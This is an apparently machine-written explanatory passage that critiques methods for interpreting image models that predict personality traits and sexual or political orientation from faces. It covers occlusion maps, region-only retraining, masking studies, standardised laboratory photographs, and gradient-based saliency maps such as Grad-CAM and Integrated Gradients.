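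The simplest remedy is to average the changes within each video and run the test on the averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust to the correlation within groups. They treat each group as a single observation if its members are perfectly correlated, and equal the ordinary standard error if they are uncorrelated. Another option is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of individual observations. For First Impressions, the groups should ideally be YouTube channels, since 181 of them supplied more than one video, usually of the same person.

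None of these corrections accounts for all the predictions coming from one trained network. Retraining the same design from different random starting weights could produce a network that relies on different regions. The 2,000 clips show how well the results generalise to other speakers, but testing whether the results hold for the design in general would require repeating the experiment on several retrained networks.

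### From regions to features

Güçlütürk and colleagues caution that the t-values don't show which features of a region matter, but another part of their study suggests some candidates. For each trait, they made one average face from the 100 highest-scoring test clips and another from the 100 lowest-scoring, once using the raters' scores and once using the network's predictions. For all five traits, the high-scoring faces were brighter and more colourful and had more positive expressions. They also looked more female, especially in the averages based on the raters' scores.

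The occlusion results don't clearly support the idea that smiles raise the predictions. If smiles raised all five scores, covering the mouth should lower them, but it raised two and had no significant average effect on the other three. These results are compatible with the blended faces, because those come from the extremes, while the occlusion averages include everyone, and many speakers may not smile in the first frame. A smile also changes the cheeks and eyes, which stay visible when grey covers the mouth. The blended faces and t-values can't show whether the network uses smiles, but an analyst could investigate further by comparing the effect of covering the mouth in smiling and non-smiling speakers.

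### Agreement with social psychology

Güçlütürk and colleagues admit that the segment results are hard to interpret, but argue that the results correspond well with findings in social psychology. They cite two studies of how people judge strangers.

In *Personality judgments based on physical appearance* (2009), Naumann, Vazire and colleagues showed observers full-body photographs and compared their impressions with reports from the people photographed and their peers. When everyone had the same pose and expression, observers judged extraversion, self-esteem and religiosity accurately. With natural poses and expressions, they were accurate for almost all of the ten traits. Clothing style, posture and facial expression all provided useful information. This makes it plausible that First Impressions raters responded to clothes and posture, and that a network trained on their ratings would too.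 But the observers judged whole photographs, so the study has no separate results for regions such as the nose or the hair, and the occlusion experiment has none for clothing or posture.

The other study, *Using Composite Images to Assess Accuracy in Personality Attribution to Faces*, fits less well. Little and Perrett (2007) photographed 191 people who had completed a personality questionnaire. For each trait and sex, they blended the faces of the 15 highest scorers into one image and those of the 15 lowest into another, and 40 people then rated the blends. The raters did better than chance on every trait except openness for women's faces, but only on extraversion for men's.

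Güçlütürk and colleagues cite Little and Perrett's study as evidence that people use different facial features to judge different traits. Little and Perrett found that attractiveness, masculinity and apparent age varied with some traits, but these are properties of a whole face, and the study didn't test individual parts. The participants also pulled back their hair, kept a neutral expression and sat in front of the same background. The study therefore can't support the occlusion results for hair or background, which account for six of the 17 significant effects.

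Blended faces also provide less evidence than the number of raters suggests. *Composite Images*, an online critique of a later study of the same kind, argues that the effective sample size was two because all 105 observers judged the same pair of faces. In Little and Perrett's study, too, everyone who judged women's extraversion saw the same two blends. Adding raters makes the estimate of how people see those two faces more precise, but it doesn't show how well the result applies to other extraverts. Counting several clips of one speaker as independent evidence creates a similar problem.

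Even if both studies were stronger, agreement with them would be weak evidence for the occlusion results. Güçlütürk and colleagues take two general points from the studies, that a person's overall appearance affects judgments and that different features matter for different traits. Almost any table with 17 significant results spread across six regions and five traits would fit both points, even if every effect were reversed. A stricter test would be to cover the mouths in the clips, ask people to rate the speakers again, and check whether the speakers' openness ratings rise as the network's did.

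## Training on the face or the background alone

Occlusion tests how a trained model responds when part of its input is hidden. An analyst can instead train a separate model on each part, such as the face or the background, and compare how well the models predict the ratings. This avoids much of the trouble with fills, because a patch that covers the face in every training image is no longer unusual at test time.

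The comparison measures how much information a region offers, not how much of it a given model uses. Even if a network trained only on backgrounds predicts conscientiousness fairly well, a network trained on whole frames may ignore the background because the face provides the same information in a form that is easier to learn. Low accuracy may mean that the region contains little information or that the network is bad at extracting it.

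In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured both how well backgrounds alone predict an object's class and how much networks rely on them. They used photographs from nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. Networks trained only on backgrounds named the class of the missing object 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure reliance, the researchers took networks trained on ordinary photographs and pasted each object onto a background from another photograph. Accuracy was 6 to 22 percentage points lower with backgrounds from random classes than with backgrounds from the object's own class. Both sets of images have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so they can't easily explain the gap. The network EfficientNet-b0 classified only 12% of backgrounds correctly when they appeared alone, close to guessing, yet its accuracy fell 12 points when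 the background came from a random class.

### Videos shared between training and test sets

In *Background Hardly Matters*, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues trained networks on separate regions of the First Impressions clips. They first had to change how the dataset was divided, because in the standard split 83% of the test clips come from the same videos as 46% of the training clips. A network could memorise that a particular bookcase goes with a high score and do well on a test clip showing the same bookcase, without learning how backgrounds in general relate to scores. Escalante and colleagues, who also report the overlap, point out that the clips come from different moments, so the pose and the view can vary. However, the room often stays the same across clips from one video.

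A network could score highly by memorising videos. If ratings of clips from the same video follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation of 0.068 mentioned earlier, two such clips differ by about 0.077 on average. A network that recognised the video and repeated the training clip's rating would therefore have an "accuracy" of about 0.92 on test clips that share a video with a training clip. The winner of a second competition on this dataset, in 2017, averaged 0.917 across the five traits. This rough estimate doesn't show that the winner memorised anything, but it does mean that a high score on the standard test set is weak evidence that a network has learned general cues.

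Liao and colleagues report that the standard training set includes 2,624 of the dataset's 2,764 speakers. Their best visual networks did clearly better on the standard split than in cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the data into new training and test sets. The researchers suspect that the standard test set happens to contain easier clips. The gap could also arise because the standard training and test sets share clips from the same videos, if cross-validation kept each video's clips together.

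Ras and colleagues sorted the videos alphabetically by name and assigned whole videos to each set. This gave 6,744 training clips from 2,060 videos, 1,580 validation clips from 500 videos and 1,676 test clips from another 500. A speaker with several videos could still appear in two sets, but few channels supplied more than one video.

### Four inputs and three networks

The researchers trained and tested each network on four versions of the frames:

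- **Face:** a crop of the face, rotated and scaled so that the eyes, nose and mouth were in roughly the same place in every image.
- **Background:** a square crop from the side of the frame farther from the face, covering a little over half of the frame. A patch in the average colour of the rest of the image replaced any part of the face that fell inside the crop.
- **Face and background:** both of these images, each with its own stream of layers.
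- **Whole frame:** the original image.

They used three networks to check that the results didn't depend on one design. The first was the image stream of the network that Güçlütürk and colleagues had examined with occlusion, retrained without sound. The second was ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, trained from random weights. The third was ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, so it started with features useful for recognising objects and scenes.

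The researchers trained each network on one random frame from each clip at a time. For testing, they ran it on every frame of a clip and averaged the predictions.

### Correlation instead of average error

Guesses near the middle of the scale score well on the usual "accuracy" measure for this dataset, which is 1 minus the mean absolute error. Ras and colleagues note that guessing the average training score for every clip gives an error of about 0.12. In the 2017 competition, constant guesses like this had an average accuracy of 0.881 across the five traits, which was better than one of the four ranked teams and only 0.036 below the winner's 0.917.

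Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, retrained the image part of the 2016 winner's network on face crops and got an accuracy of 0.912, compared with 0.909 for whole frames. The difference of 0.003 is about a twelfth of the gap in accuracy between a constant prediction and the 2017 winner. They used the standard split and didn't train a network on backgrounds alone.

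Ras and colleagues therefore compared Pearson correlations,

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where X is the set of predictions, Y the set of ratings, cov their covariance and σ a standard deviation. Predictions that vary slightly around the mean without tracking the ratings have a small error but a correlation near 0. The researchers had noticed this combination of low error and low correlation in their own networks, especially for agreeableness, whose ratings fall in a narrow range.

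Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. Predictions of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for speakers rated 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a correlation of 1, although two of them are far off. This matters little for measuring how much information they carry about the ratings, since rescaling would correct the predictions.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers averaged the five predicted traits for each clip into one number, did the same with the ratings, and correlated the two averages. High scores were favourable on all five scales, including neuroticism, where a high score meant "comfortable", so the correlation measures how well a network predicts a generally good impression. A cue in the room that raises conscientiousness ratings and lowers extraversion ratings by the same amount has no effect on the average.

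### What the networks could predict

To compare two correlations, Ras and colleagues used the Fisher transformation, which makes differences between correlations easier to test:

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(N₁ − 3) + 1/(N₂ − 3)).

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and N₁ and N₂ are both 1,676, so the denominator is 0.035. In the table, a positive z means the face network did better. The researchers' significance threshold corresponds to a z of about 2.13.

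| Network | Face against background | Face against face and background | Face against whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güçlütürk and colleagues' image stream | 6.83 | 4.91 | 5.96 |
| ResNet18, random start | 5.08 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 3.71 | 3.11 | −1.10 |

All three networks had higher correlations when trained on the face alone than when trained on the background alone. A z-value can be converted into the size of the difference if one of the two correlations is known. For example, if each face network had a correlation of 0.50, the background networks would have correlations of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.40.

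Adding the background to the face lowered the correlation in all three networks, and the drop was significant in two. The background alone still predicted the ratings better than chance, with p-values below 0.00001. With 1,676 clips, a correlation of only about 0.1 is enough to produce p-values that small.

The test treats all these clips as independent, although they come from 500 videos. If clips from the same video added no new evidence, which is the extreme case, every z-value would shrink by almost half. The z-values for the face's advantage over the background would then be 3.7, 2.8 and 2.0, and the lowest, for the pretrained network, would fall just short of the threshold. However, the formula also assumes that the two correlations come from different clips, and using the same clips for both, as here, usually makes the test too cautious. The face's advantage is probably real in all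 three cases, but least certain for the pretrained network.

Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers prepared the images. They aligned the faces, which made them more alike and can't be done in the same way with rooms. They also enlarged the faces, which gave the network more detail than a small face in a wide frame would. The average spread of pixel values around the mean image was 54.1 for faces and 71.6 for backgrounds, and Ras and colleagues acknowledge that this makes faces easier to learn from. The 2,060 training videos may also contain too few examples of background objects, such as bookcases, for a network to learn how they relate to their owners' traits.

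### Does the background hardly matter?

The paper's title overstates its findings, which are that the face was more informative and that the background didn't measurably improve predictions. The "background" also included the body, which Ras and colleagues deliberately left in to find out whether anything other than the face affected the predictions. It probably included some hair as well. The above-chance predictions could therefore come from a suit, shoulders or long hair, all of which may also indicate gender or age. The face also indicates gender and age, so the background could predict the ratings on its own and still add little to predictions made from the face.

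The drop after adding the background is weak evidence that the background is useless. The combined network kept the finished face and background streams fixed and trained only the final layer, which computes approximately

w_F · h_F + w_B · h_B + c,

where h_F and h_B are the features from the two streams, w_F and w_B their weights and c a constant. Setting w_B to zero and copying w_F and c from the face network would reproduce the face network's predictions exactly. If the combined network does worse, training has found poor weights. Ras and colleagues compare the background to noise that drowns out the signal from the face, but a well-trained final layer could have ignored it.

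One possible cause is that the final layer was trained on the same clips as the two streams. If the background stream had memorised many of the rooms in those clips, its features would predict the training ratings much better than the ratings of new speakers, and the final layer would rely on those features too heavily. Training the final layer on clips that neither stream had used would reduce this problem.

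Fixed streams also rule out some useful combinations. In the earlier example of the flushed face, the colour of the wall helps only because it reveals the tint of the lamp. A stream trained on backgrounds alone may not preserve that colour, since it doesn't predict the rating by itself, and the final layer can't recover it once it is lost.

The whole-frame networks don't have this limitation, because all their layers trained together. The pretrained network did slightly better on whole frames than on faces, though not significantly. If the face network's correlation were 0.50, the whole-frame network's would be 0.53, with a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.57, so the rest of the frame may give no benefit or a worthwhile one. The other two networks did worse on whole frames, significantly so for Güçlütürk and colleagues' image stream. Without pretraining, a network has to learn to find the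 face as well as interpret it, so worse performance on whole frames may be due more to the harder task than to any lack of information in the background.

Liao and colleagues also found mixed results on the standard split. Across their networks, aligned faces gave an average concordance 1.62 percentage points higher than full frames, but for most networks the choice made little difference. A network that processes short sequences of frames did better with full frames. They suggest that it may have picked up head and body movements, or the type of room.

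### Why occlusion found background effects

Güçlütürk and colleagues found that covering the background with grey raised predicted extraversion and lowered predicted conscientiousness. This doesn't strictly contradict the retraining results. A network can respond to the background without gaining accuracy from it, and the network in the occlusion experiment was trained on different clips, with sound. The opposite effects on the two traits would also partly cancel in the average that Ras and colleagues analysed. Still, Ras and colleagues' results make it unclear what the occlusion experiment detected, and there are at least three possibilities.

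Ras and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised videos from its training set, which could explain why background objects affected the scores in some of the sliding-square maps. Memorisation is a less natural explanation for the average effects of hiding the whole background, because a memorised room should raise the scores of highly rated speakers and lower those of speakers with low ratings. Across 2,000 clips, the effects of hiding rooms would then largely cancel out.

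A consistent shift is easier to explain as distortion from the grey fill, because covering a large part of the frame in grey could push most predictions in the same direction. Güçlütürk and colleagues didn't use control masks, so they can't rule this out.

The third possibility is that the network does use a weak cue. The background networks' above-chance predictions show that such cues exist, at least if the background includes the body. The effect of hiding a cue that raises some speakers' scores and lowers others' would also tend to average out. A consistent shift would be more likely if the grey hid something most speakers share, such as visible clothing.

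### A test that could separate the explanations

Xiao and colleagues' background swaps suggest a suitable test. An analyst would train a network on one set of videos, cut speakers out of new videos along with their hair and clothes, and place each speaker in two real rooms. One room would come from a speaker with a high conscientiousness rating and the other from a speaker with a low one. The effect of the room is then

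U = average of [f(speaker in high-rated room) − f(speaker in low-rated room)].

Both images are composites, so the effects of rough edges and mismatched lighting should mostly cancel. The analyst would calculate U once with rooms from the training videos and once with rooms from videos the network had never processed, and would also cover the original rooms with grey.

| Explanation | U with rooms from training videos | U with new rooms | Average shift with grey |
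|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised videos | Positive | About zero | Probably small |
| Distortion by the fill | About zero | About zero | Clear, and dependent on the fill |
| Real use of a weak cue | Positive | Positive | Possible |

More than one explanation may be true. For example, if U is 0.030 with training rooms and 0.010 with new ones, the network uses a general cue, and memorisation probably accounts for most of the remaining 0.020. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of rooms have similar ratings.

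Replacing each room with a random real one would help to isolate the effect of grey. Since the replacements come from the same kinds of rooms as the originals, they should barely change the average score, apart from any effect of the cutting and pasting. If grey shifts the average much more, the grey itself is probably responsible. The analyst could also try other plain backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, places cut-out objects on black, white and 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. If the average shift changes size or direction between such fills, the loss of the room can't be its only cause.

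Because the speakers keep their clothes, the test would isolate the effect of the room, which neither experiment did. Testing the effect of clothing would require swapping the clothes and keeping the room fixed, although clothes are harder to change realistically than the room.

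## Political and sexual orientation: face, grooming or photograph

A model that predicts self-reported political or sexual orientation from photographs people chose themselves may be responding to the shape of their faces, to grooming such as make-up and beards, or to the way they take pictures. Only the first would be a discovery about faces, and researchers have masked, blurred and restaged photographs to find out which of these drives the predictions.

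### The 2018 study

The dispute began with a 2018 paper on sexual orientation by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. In an online note with the same title, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang summarise the study and answer its critics. The study used over 35,000 pictures of gay and straight people, all white, from a US dating website. Like Kosinski's later model for political orientation, the model was a logistic regression fitted to the output of a face-recognition network. The network, VGG-Face, produced 4,096 numbers for each picture, which were condensed to 500.

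The accuracy measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives the gay person the higher score in a pair of one gay and one straight person. Guessing gives 0.5. With one picture per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five pictures, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges reached 0.61 and 0.54.

An AUC of 0.91 measures how well the model ranks people, not the percentage it classifies correctly. In Kosinski and Wang's example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, the 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 gay men and 53 straight ones.

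Wang and Kosinski masked parts of the pictures and mapped how the classifier's output changed. Masking parts of the face changed the output much more than masking the background. They concluded that the classifier relied on the face and not the background.

Wang and Kosinski also averaged the faces that the classifier ranked as most likely to be gay or straight. The averaged gay male face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the straight male one. The averaged lesbian face had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the straight female one. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to too little exposure to androgens (male hormones) before birth in men and too much in women. Androgens also affect the face, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces for gay men and slightly masculine ones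 for lesbians.

Kosinski and Wang say this match doesn't prove the theory, but they count it as evidence that the classifier responds to real differences between faces. This evidence is weak because grooming follows the same pattern. The average lesbian face had less eye make-up, a higher neckline and a shadow on the forehead from baseball caps. A classifier that detected only caps and make-up would also tend to pick out people with a gender-atypical appearance. The visible necklines show that the crops contained more than faces.

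### Eyeshadow, beards and the height of the camera

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue that presentation could explain the result. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians reported wearing eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and lesbians were more likely than their straight counterparts to report wearing glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men.

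A single habit can predict a surprising amount. Suppose a share p of straight women and a share q of lesbians wear eyeshadow. Given one woman from each group, the rule is to guess that the one with eyeshadow is straight, and to toss a coin if both or neither wear it. This rule is right with probability

1/2 + (p − q)/2.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that a rule based on one question could pick out the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time, which implies that the two groups' answers differed by about 26 percentage points. Adding six questions about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised the figure to 70%, almost the same as the 71% the network achieved for women using one picture. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

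They don't give a matching figure for men, for whom the network did considerably better. The survey also covered different people from those on the dating website. It shows that presentation carries enough information to match the network's accuracy for women, but it doesn't show that the network used that information.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute the difference in jaws to camera height. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, as in the average face of straight men. The nostrils are also more visible from below, and they were darker in the average faces of straight men and lesbians than in those of gay men and straight women. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might explain straight men's darker skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors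 and slightly more likely to report a tan.

### The authors' answer

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but argue that their faces differ too. Their most general argument is that VGG-Face learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should concentrate on features that don't change. This is only partly true. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe tests by Tom White in which a classifier using VGG-Face's output distinguished happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time. Another identified which faces were turned to the right in 576 test images without a mistake. A regression fitted to VGG-Face's output can therefore use expression and pose.

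Kosinski and Wang also report similar accuracy on Facebook pictures, so the result doesn't depend on how people present themselves to potential partners. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, and 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

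The outline of the face is better evidence that the model uses facial shape rather than grooming. A model given only the outline was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% accurate for women, and neither eyeshadow nor a tan changes the outline of a jaw. Camera height can, though, so the strength of this evidence depends on how much camera angles differ between the groups.

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, tested some of these explanations with 20,910 dating pictures from many countries. The same kind of network reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. A second model, given only distances between points on the face, reached 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women.

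Camera height seems to explain little of this. The correlation between sexual orientation and the vertical angle of the head was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. If the angles are normally distributed and the groups equally large, ranking people by angle alone would correctly order about 52% of gay-straight pairs of men and 56% of such pairs of women. Leuner also balanced the men's pictures so that half of each group had facial hair, and the network's AUC was still 0.67. Balancing the pictures for glasses gave the same AUC.

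These are good reasons to doubt that any one of the critics' explanations is sufficient. Several together could still be sufficient, since Leuner controlled for beards and glasses separately and didn't control for make-up or smiles. The angles are also software estimates from the same pictures.

Leuner's results weaken the argument based on the facial outline. In Wang and Kosinski's data, the outline predicted sexual orientation at least as well as any other part of the face. In Leuner's data, the outline was the least informative part for women, and the eyes were the most informative for both sexes. A hormonal effect on the jaw should appear in both datasets. However, Leuner's sample was younger and more ethnically mixed, which makes the results harder to compare.

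In a smaller test, Leuner ran the models on six portraits of the three critics, each of whom had posed once in a stereotypically straight style and once in a stereotypically gay one. No model changed its label for any of them. This is limited evidence that style doesn't affect the scores, because a label changes only when the score crosses 0.5. A new pair of glasses could move a score from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the label, and comparing the scores would have revealed such a shift.

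### Blurred faces and thin borders

Leuner's third model received each picture as a grid of 5 by 5 coloured pixels, in which no nose or jaw is recognisable. Its AUC was 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, almost the same as for the model that used facial distances. With each picture reduced to a single colour, the AUC was barely above chance.

The colours might reflect skin, make-up, lighting, editing or the website the picture came from. About 90% of the pictures of gay men that Leuner downloaded came from a site for gay men, and 93% of the pictures of lesbians came from a site for lesbians. All the pictures of straight people came from a third site. Leuner mentions that websites may compress images differently, and a model that detected such differences could do well without learning anything about the people. The full network could have used these differences too, so the problem affects the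 whole replication.

Dawei Wang, who did not co-write the 2018 paper, avoided this problem in a doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), by taking all the pictures from one US dating website. Wang repeated the 2018 method with 5,124 men and 10,340 women and obtained an average AUC of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women. Wang then covered the centre of every picture with a rectangle and fitted a new classifier to the masked pictures for each of 29 rectangle sizes. The largest rectangle covered 96.7% of the picture, which leaves a border just under two pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The classifiers did better than chance at every size, for both men and women.

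The rectangle is the same for everyone, so its outline carries no information about the person. But as with the networks trained on backgrounds alone, the test measures the information available in the border, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Wang goes further in the journal version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), and concludes that the algorithm used these differences in presentation.

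The border of a close crop may contain hair, a collar or the brim of a cap as well as background. The result shows that something outside the centre of the face is informative, which could be grooming, clothing, the room or the light.

It is unclear how informative the half-covered pictures are. Wang describes the effects as large or huge, citing a Cohen's d (the gap between two groups in standard deviations) of 2.3 for women with half the picture covered. But by the usual conversion, the AUC of 0.70 for uncovered pictures corresponds to a d of about 0.75. Covering half the picture lowered the AUC, so d can't have risen to 2.3.

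Wang also tested the hormonal explanation for skin colour by measuring the brightness of the face and its surroundings separately. Gay men's faces and backgrounds were both brighter than straight men's, by similar amounts. Lesbians' faces and backgrounds were both darker than straight women's. This suggests that the differences come from lighting, editing or location more than from skin. A classifier still did better than chance after Wang blurred each picture until only its average red, green and blue brightness remained.

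But brightness can't explain most of the original accuracy. Sexual orientation accounted for 0.8% of the variation in brightness among men and 0.2% among women. Under the same assumptions as for camera angle, ranking by brightness would put only about 55% of pairs of men in the right order.

### Controlling the photograph

Masking and blurring alter pictures that people have already chosen. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) took new ones. They recruited participants at a private university and photographed them against a neutral background from a fixed distance. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off jewellery, shaved off any facial hair and wiped off make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. Hair ties, pins and a headband held their hair back. Participants faced the camera with a neutral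 expression, and the researchers cropped each picture from the hairline to the chin.

For the 591 people with complete data, a regression on 256-number face descriptors predicted answers to five questions about voting and political views. The researchers first removed the part of those answers that age, gender and ethnicity could predict. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.22, which puts two random people in the right order about 57% of the time.

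They then applied a model fitted to the white participants to official pictures of 3,401 politicians from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Its predictions correlated with party at 0.13 overall, 0.12 among women, 0.10 among men, 0.14 for smiling faces and 0.10 for unsmiling ones.

This is the best evidence that faces themselves carry some information about political orientation. The model had almost no make-up, beards or smiles to learn from, yet it worked on older people in three countries. The human raters' judgments are weaker evidence. With 11 raters per face, their average judgments reached a correlation of 0.21, but that was the highest correlation among 15 group sizes and came from only 145 faces. The correlation was 0.10 with eight raters and 0.02 with 13.

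The success with politicians could still depend partly on presentation. Kosinski and colleagues note that one number in a face descriptor can combine several features. A number that reflects jaw size in the laboratory might also change with a beard or the height of the camera in an official portrait, and conservative and liberal politicians may also differ in these. Lower-face size was the only facial measurement clearly associated with political orientation, and it tended to be smaller in liberals. On its own, it predicted political orientation with a correlation of 0.11 among the 436 white participants.

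### What the 7-pixel squares can show

Kosinski and colleagues used these 436 people's pictures to find which parts of the image affected the predictions. They divided each picture into a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each 7 pixels wide. For each square, they masked it in all the pictures, made the predictions again and averaged the absolute changes. The largest average change was 0.09 standard deviations. The influential areas were the groove above the upper lip, the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Hair and background "played virtually no role in prediction", and the researchers take this as confirmation that they had controlled for both.

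This is a sensible check on the study's own photographs. If the headband had left a revealing fringe visible on many people, the squares along the hairline might have shown it. But the participants had tied back their hair, the backdrop was neutral and the crop began at the hairline, so the model had very little hair or background to use. The result can't be applied to profile pictures, where hair and background vary freely.

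Even for the laboratory pictures, the check could miss political information in the background. If the lights were slightly brighter on days when more conservatives came in, every patch of backdrop would show it, so masking one square, about 0.1% of the image, would leave the same information in all the others. The same problem may explain why the background looked unimportant in the 2018 maps although Wang could predict sexual orientation from a thin border. Hiding all the hair and backdrop at once would be a stricter test, as would fitting a new model to the border of the laboratory pictures. If the controls worked, that model should do no better than chance.

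The description of the procedure also leaves some doubt about what the map measures. Kosinski and colleagues "reran the procedure" from their first study for each square, which may mean that they fitted the regression again. Their type of regression keeps only some of the 256 numbers. Fitting it to slightly different pictures can change which numbers it keeps, and this can change the predictions more than hiding the square would on its own.

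A change in the predictions is also different from a loss of accuracy. Let r be the correlation between predictions and actual scores before masking. Let s be the standard deviation of the changes, in units of the standard deviation of the predictions, and c the correlation between the changes and the actual scores. If the changes are unrelated to the original predictions, the correlation after masking is

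r′ = (r + sc) / √(1 + s²).

For normally distributed changes with a mean of zero, an average absolute change of 0.09 means that s is about 0.113. Starting from r = 0.22, three invented values of c give:

| Correlation of the changes with actual scores | Accuracy after masking |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.207 |
| 0 | 0.219 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 |

In the last row, hiding the square improves the predictions, so the square had been making them less accurate. On the map it would have the same colour as the square in the first row, which made the predictions more accurate. A value near zero is easier to interpret, because a square that hardly changes any prediction can't contribute much to accuracy on its own. To show which regions help, the researchers would have to report r′ for each region along with the size of the change.

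### Masking or standardising

Masking the background, like cropping tightly, leaves the effects of lighting, camera angle, expression and make-up on the face. Standardising the photograph controls for these when the picture is taken, and it avoids having to fill in masked pixels.

| Possible source of the prediction | Hiding everything but the face | Standardising the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Room and clothing | Removed | Removed or made uniform |
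| Hairstyle | Mostly removed | Mostly removed |
| Lighting | Still affects the face | Held nearly constant |
| Camera angle and expression | Remain | Held nearly constant |
| Make-up and beards | Remain | Removed |
| Plucked eyebrows, tan and body weight | Remain | Remain |
| Bone structure | Remains | Remains |

The sixth row limits what the 2024 study can show about "stable" features. Removing makeup and shaving facial hair doesn't undo eyebrow plucking, and the eyebrows were among the most influential areas on the map. Kosinski and colleagues themselves suggest that diet, sunlight and habitual smiling may cause facial differences between people with different political orientations. A correlation that remains after standardising may therefore still come from the way people live.

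Standardising photographs also makes large samples harder to collect. Kosinski and colleagues had 591 participants, mostly young and liberal, while Kosinski's 2021 study had about a million profile pictures. Standardising also produces a different model, so an analyst who wants to know what an existing model uses in profile pictures has to mask or edit those pictures. Laboratory photographs are better for testing whether a face is informative without its usual presentation. For sexual orientation, Leuner and Wang both relied on dating pictures, and Leuner leaves open how much of the accuracy comes from facial structure.

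The difference in accuracy between the two political studies doesn't isolate the effect of presentation. Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 result to a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.22 in their own study, but point out that their smaller training sample would also lower accuracy. A fairer comparison would use both a profile picture and a laboratory photograph of each participant. Researchers could train one model on each set and test both models on both kinds of picture of new people. If the profile-picture model did well on new profile pictures but failed on laboratory photographs of the same people, it would probably depend on presentation. If it did about equally well on both, the face would be the more likely explanation.

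## Comparing occlusion with gradient and activation maps

An analyst with access to a trait model's internals can use its gradients or activations to compute how important each image region is, without hiding any of them. This usually takes far fewer runs than moving a square across the image, and it avoids disturbing the network with a grey patch. The resulting maps can look like occlusion maps, but they don't measure how much the score changes when a region is hidden.

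### How the maps assign importance

The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each shows how strongly one feature responds at each position. Class activation mapping (CAM) works for networks that average every feature map over all positions and then add up the averages with weights. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activity of feature k at position (i, j), wₖ its weight and Z the number of positions, the score is

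S = (1/Z) Σₖ wₖ Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)].

The second version only changes the order of addition, so that the sum in brackets is the contribution of a single position. Güçlütürk and colleagues' personality network averages its image features in this way, so CAM could divide the image's part of an extraversion score exactly among positions. However, each position in the last layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the value at a position over the wall may partly reflect the face beside it.

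Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks. As Selvaraju and colleagues explain, it replaces the weight wₖ with an average gradient, which is the rate at which the score y changes when the feature's activity changes slightly:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its map to zero. This makes sense for identifying objects, because negative evidence often belongs to other objects in the image. For a trait score, however, it hides regions that lower the prediction, such as a beard that reduces predicted agreeableness. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a second map that shows these regions. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16-pixel square of a 224-pixel image, an area that could contain a whole eye.

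Integrated Gradients assigns importance to individual pixels. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and moves to the real image along a straight line, as *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes. A pixel with value x and baseline value b gets

(x − b) × the average gradient of the score for that pixel along the line.

In Integrated Gradients, the pixel values add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for the baseline. The baseline has much the same weakness as an occlusion fill. In *IG2* (2024), the method with a black baseline wrongly ignored black pixels when explaining why a classifier labelled a celebrity's hair as black.

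An analyst can get region scores from any of these maps by overlaying a face parser's masks and adding up the values inside each segment. Dividing each sum by the total for all segments gives that segment's share, which tends to be larger for larger segments.

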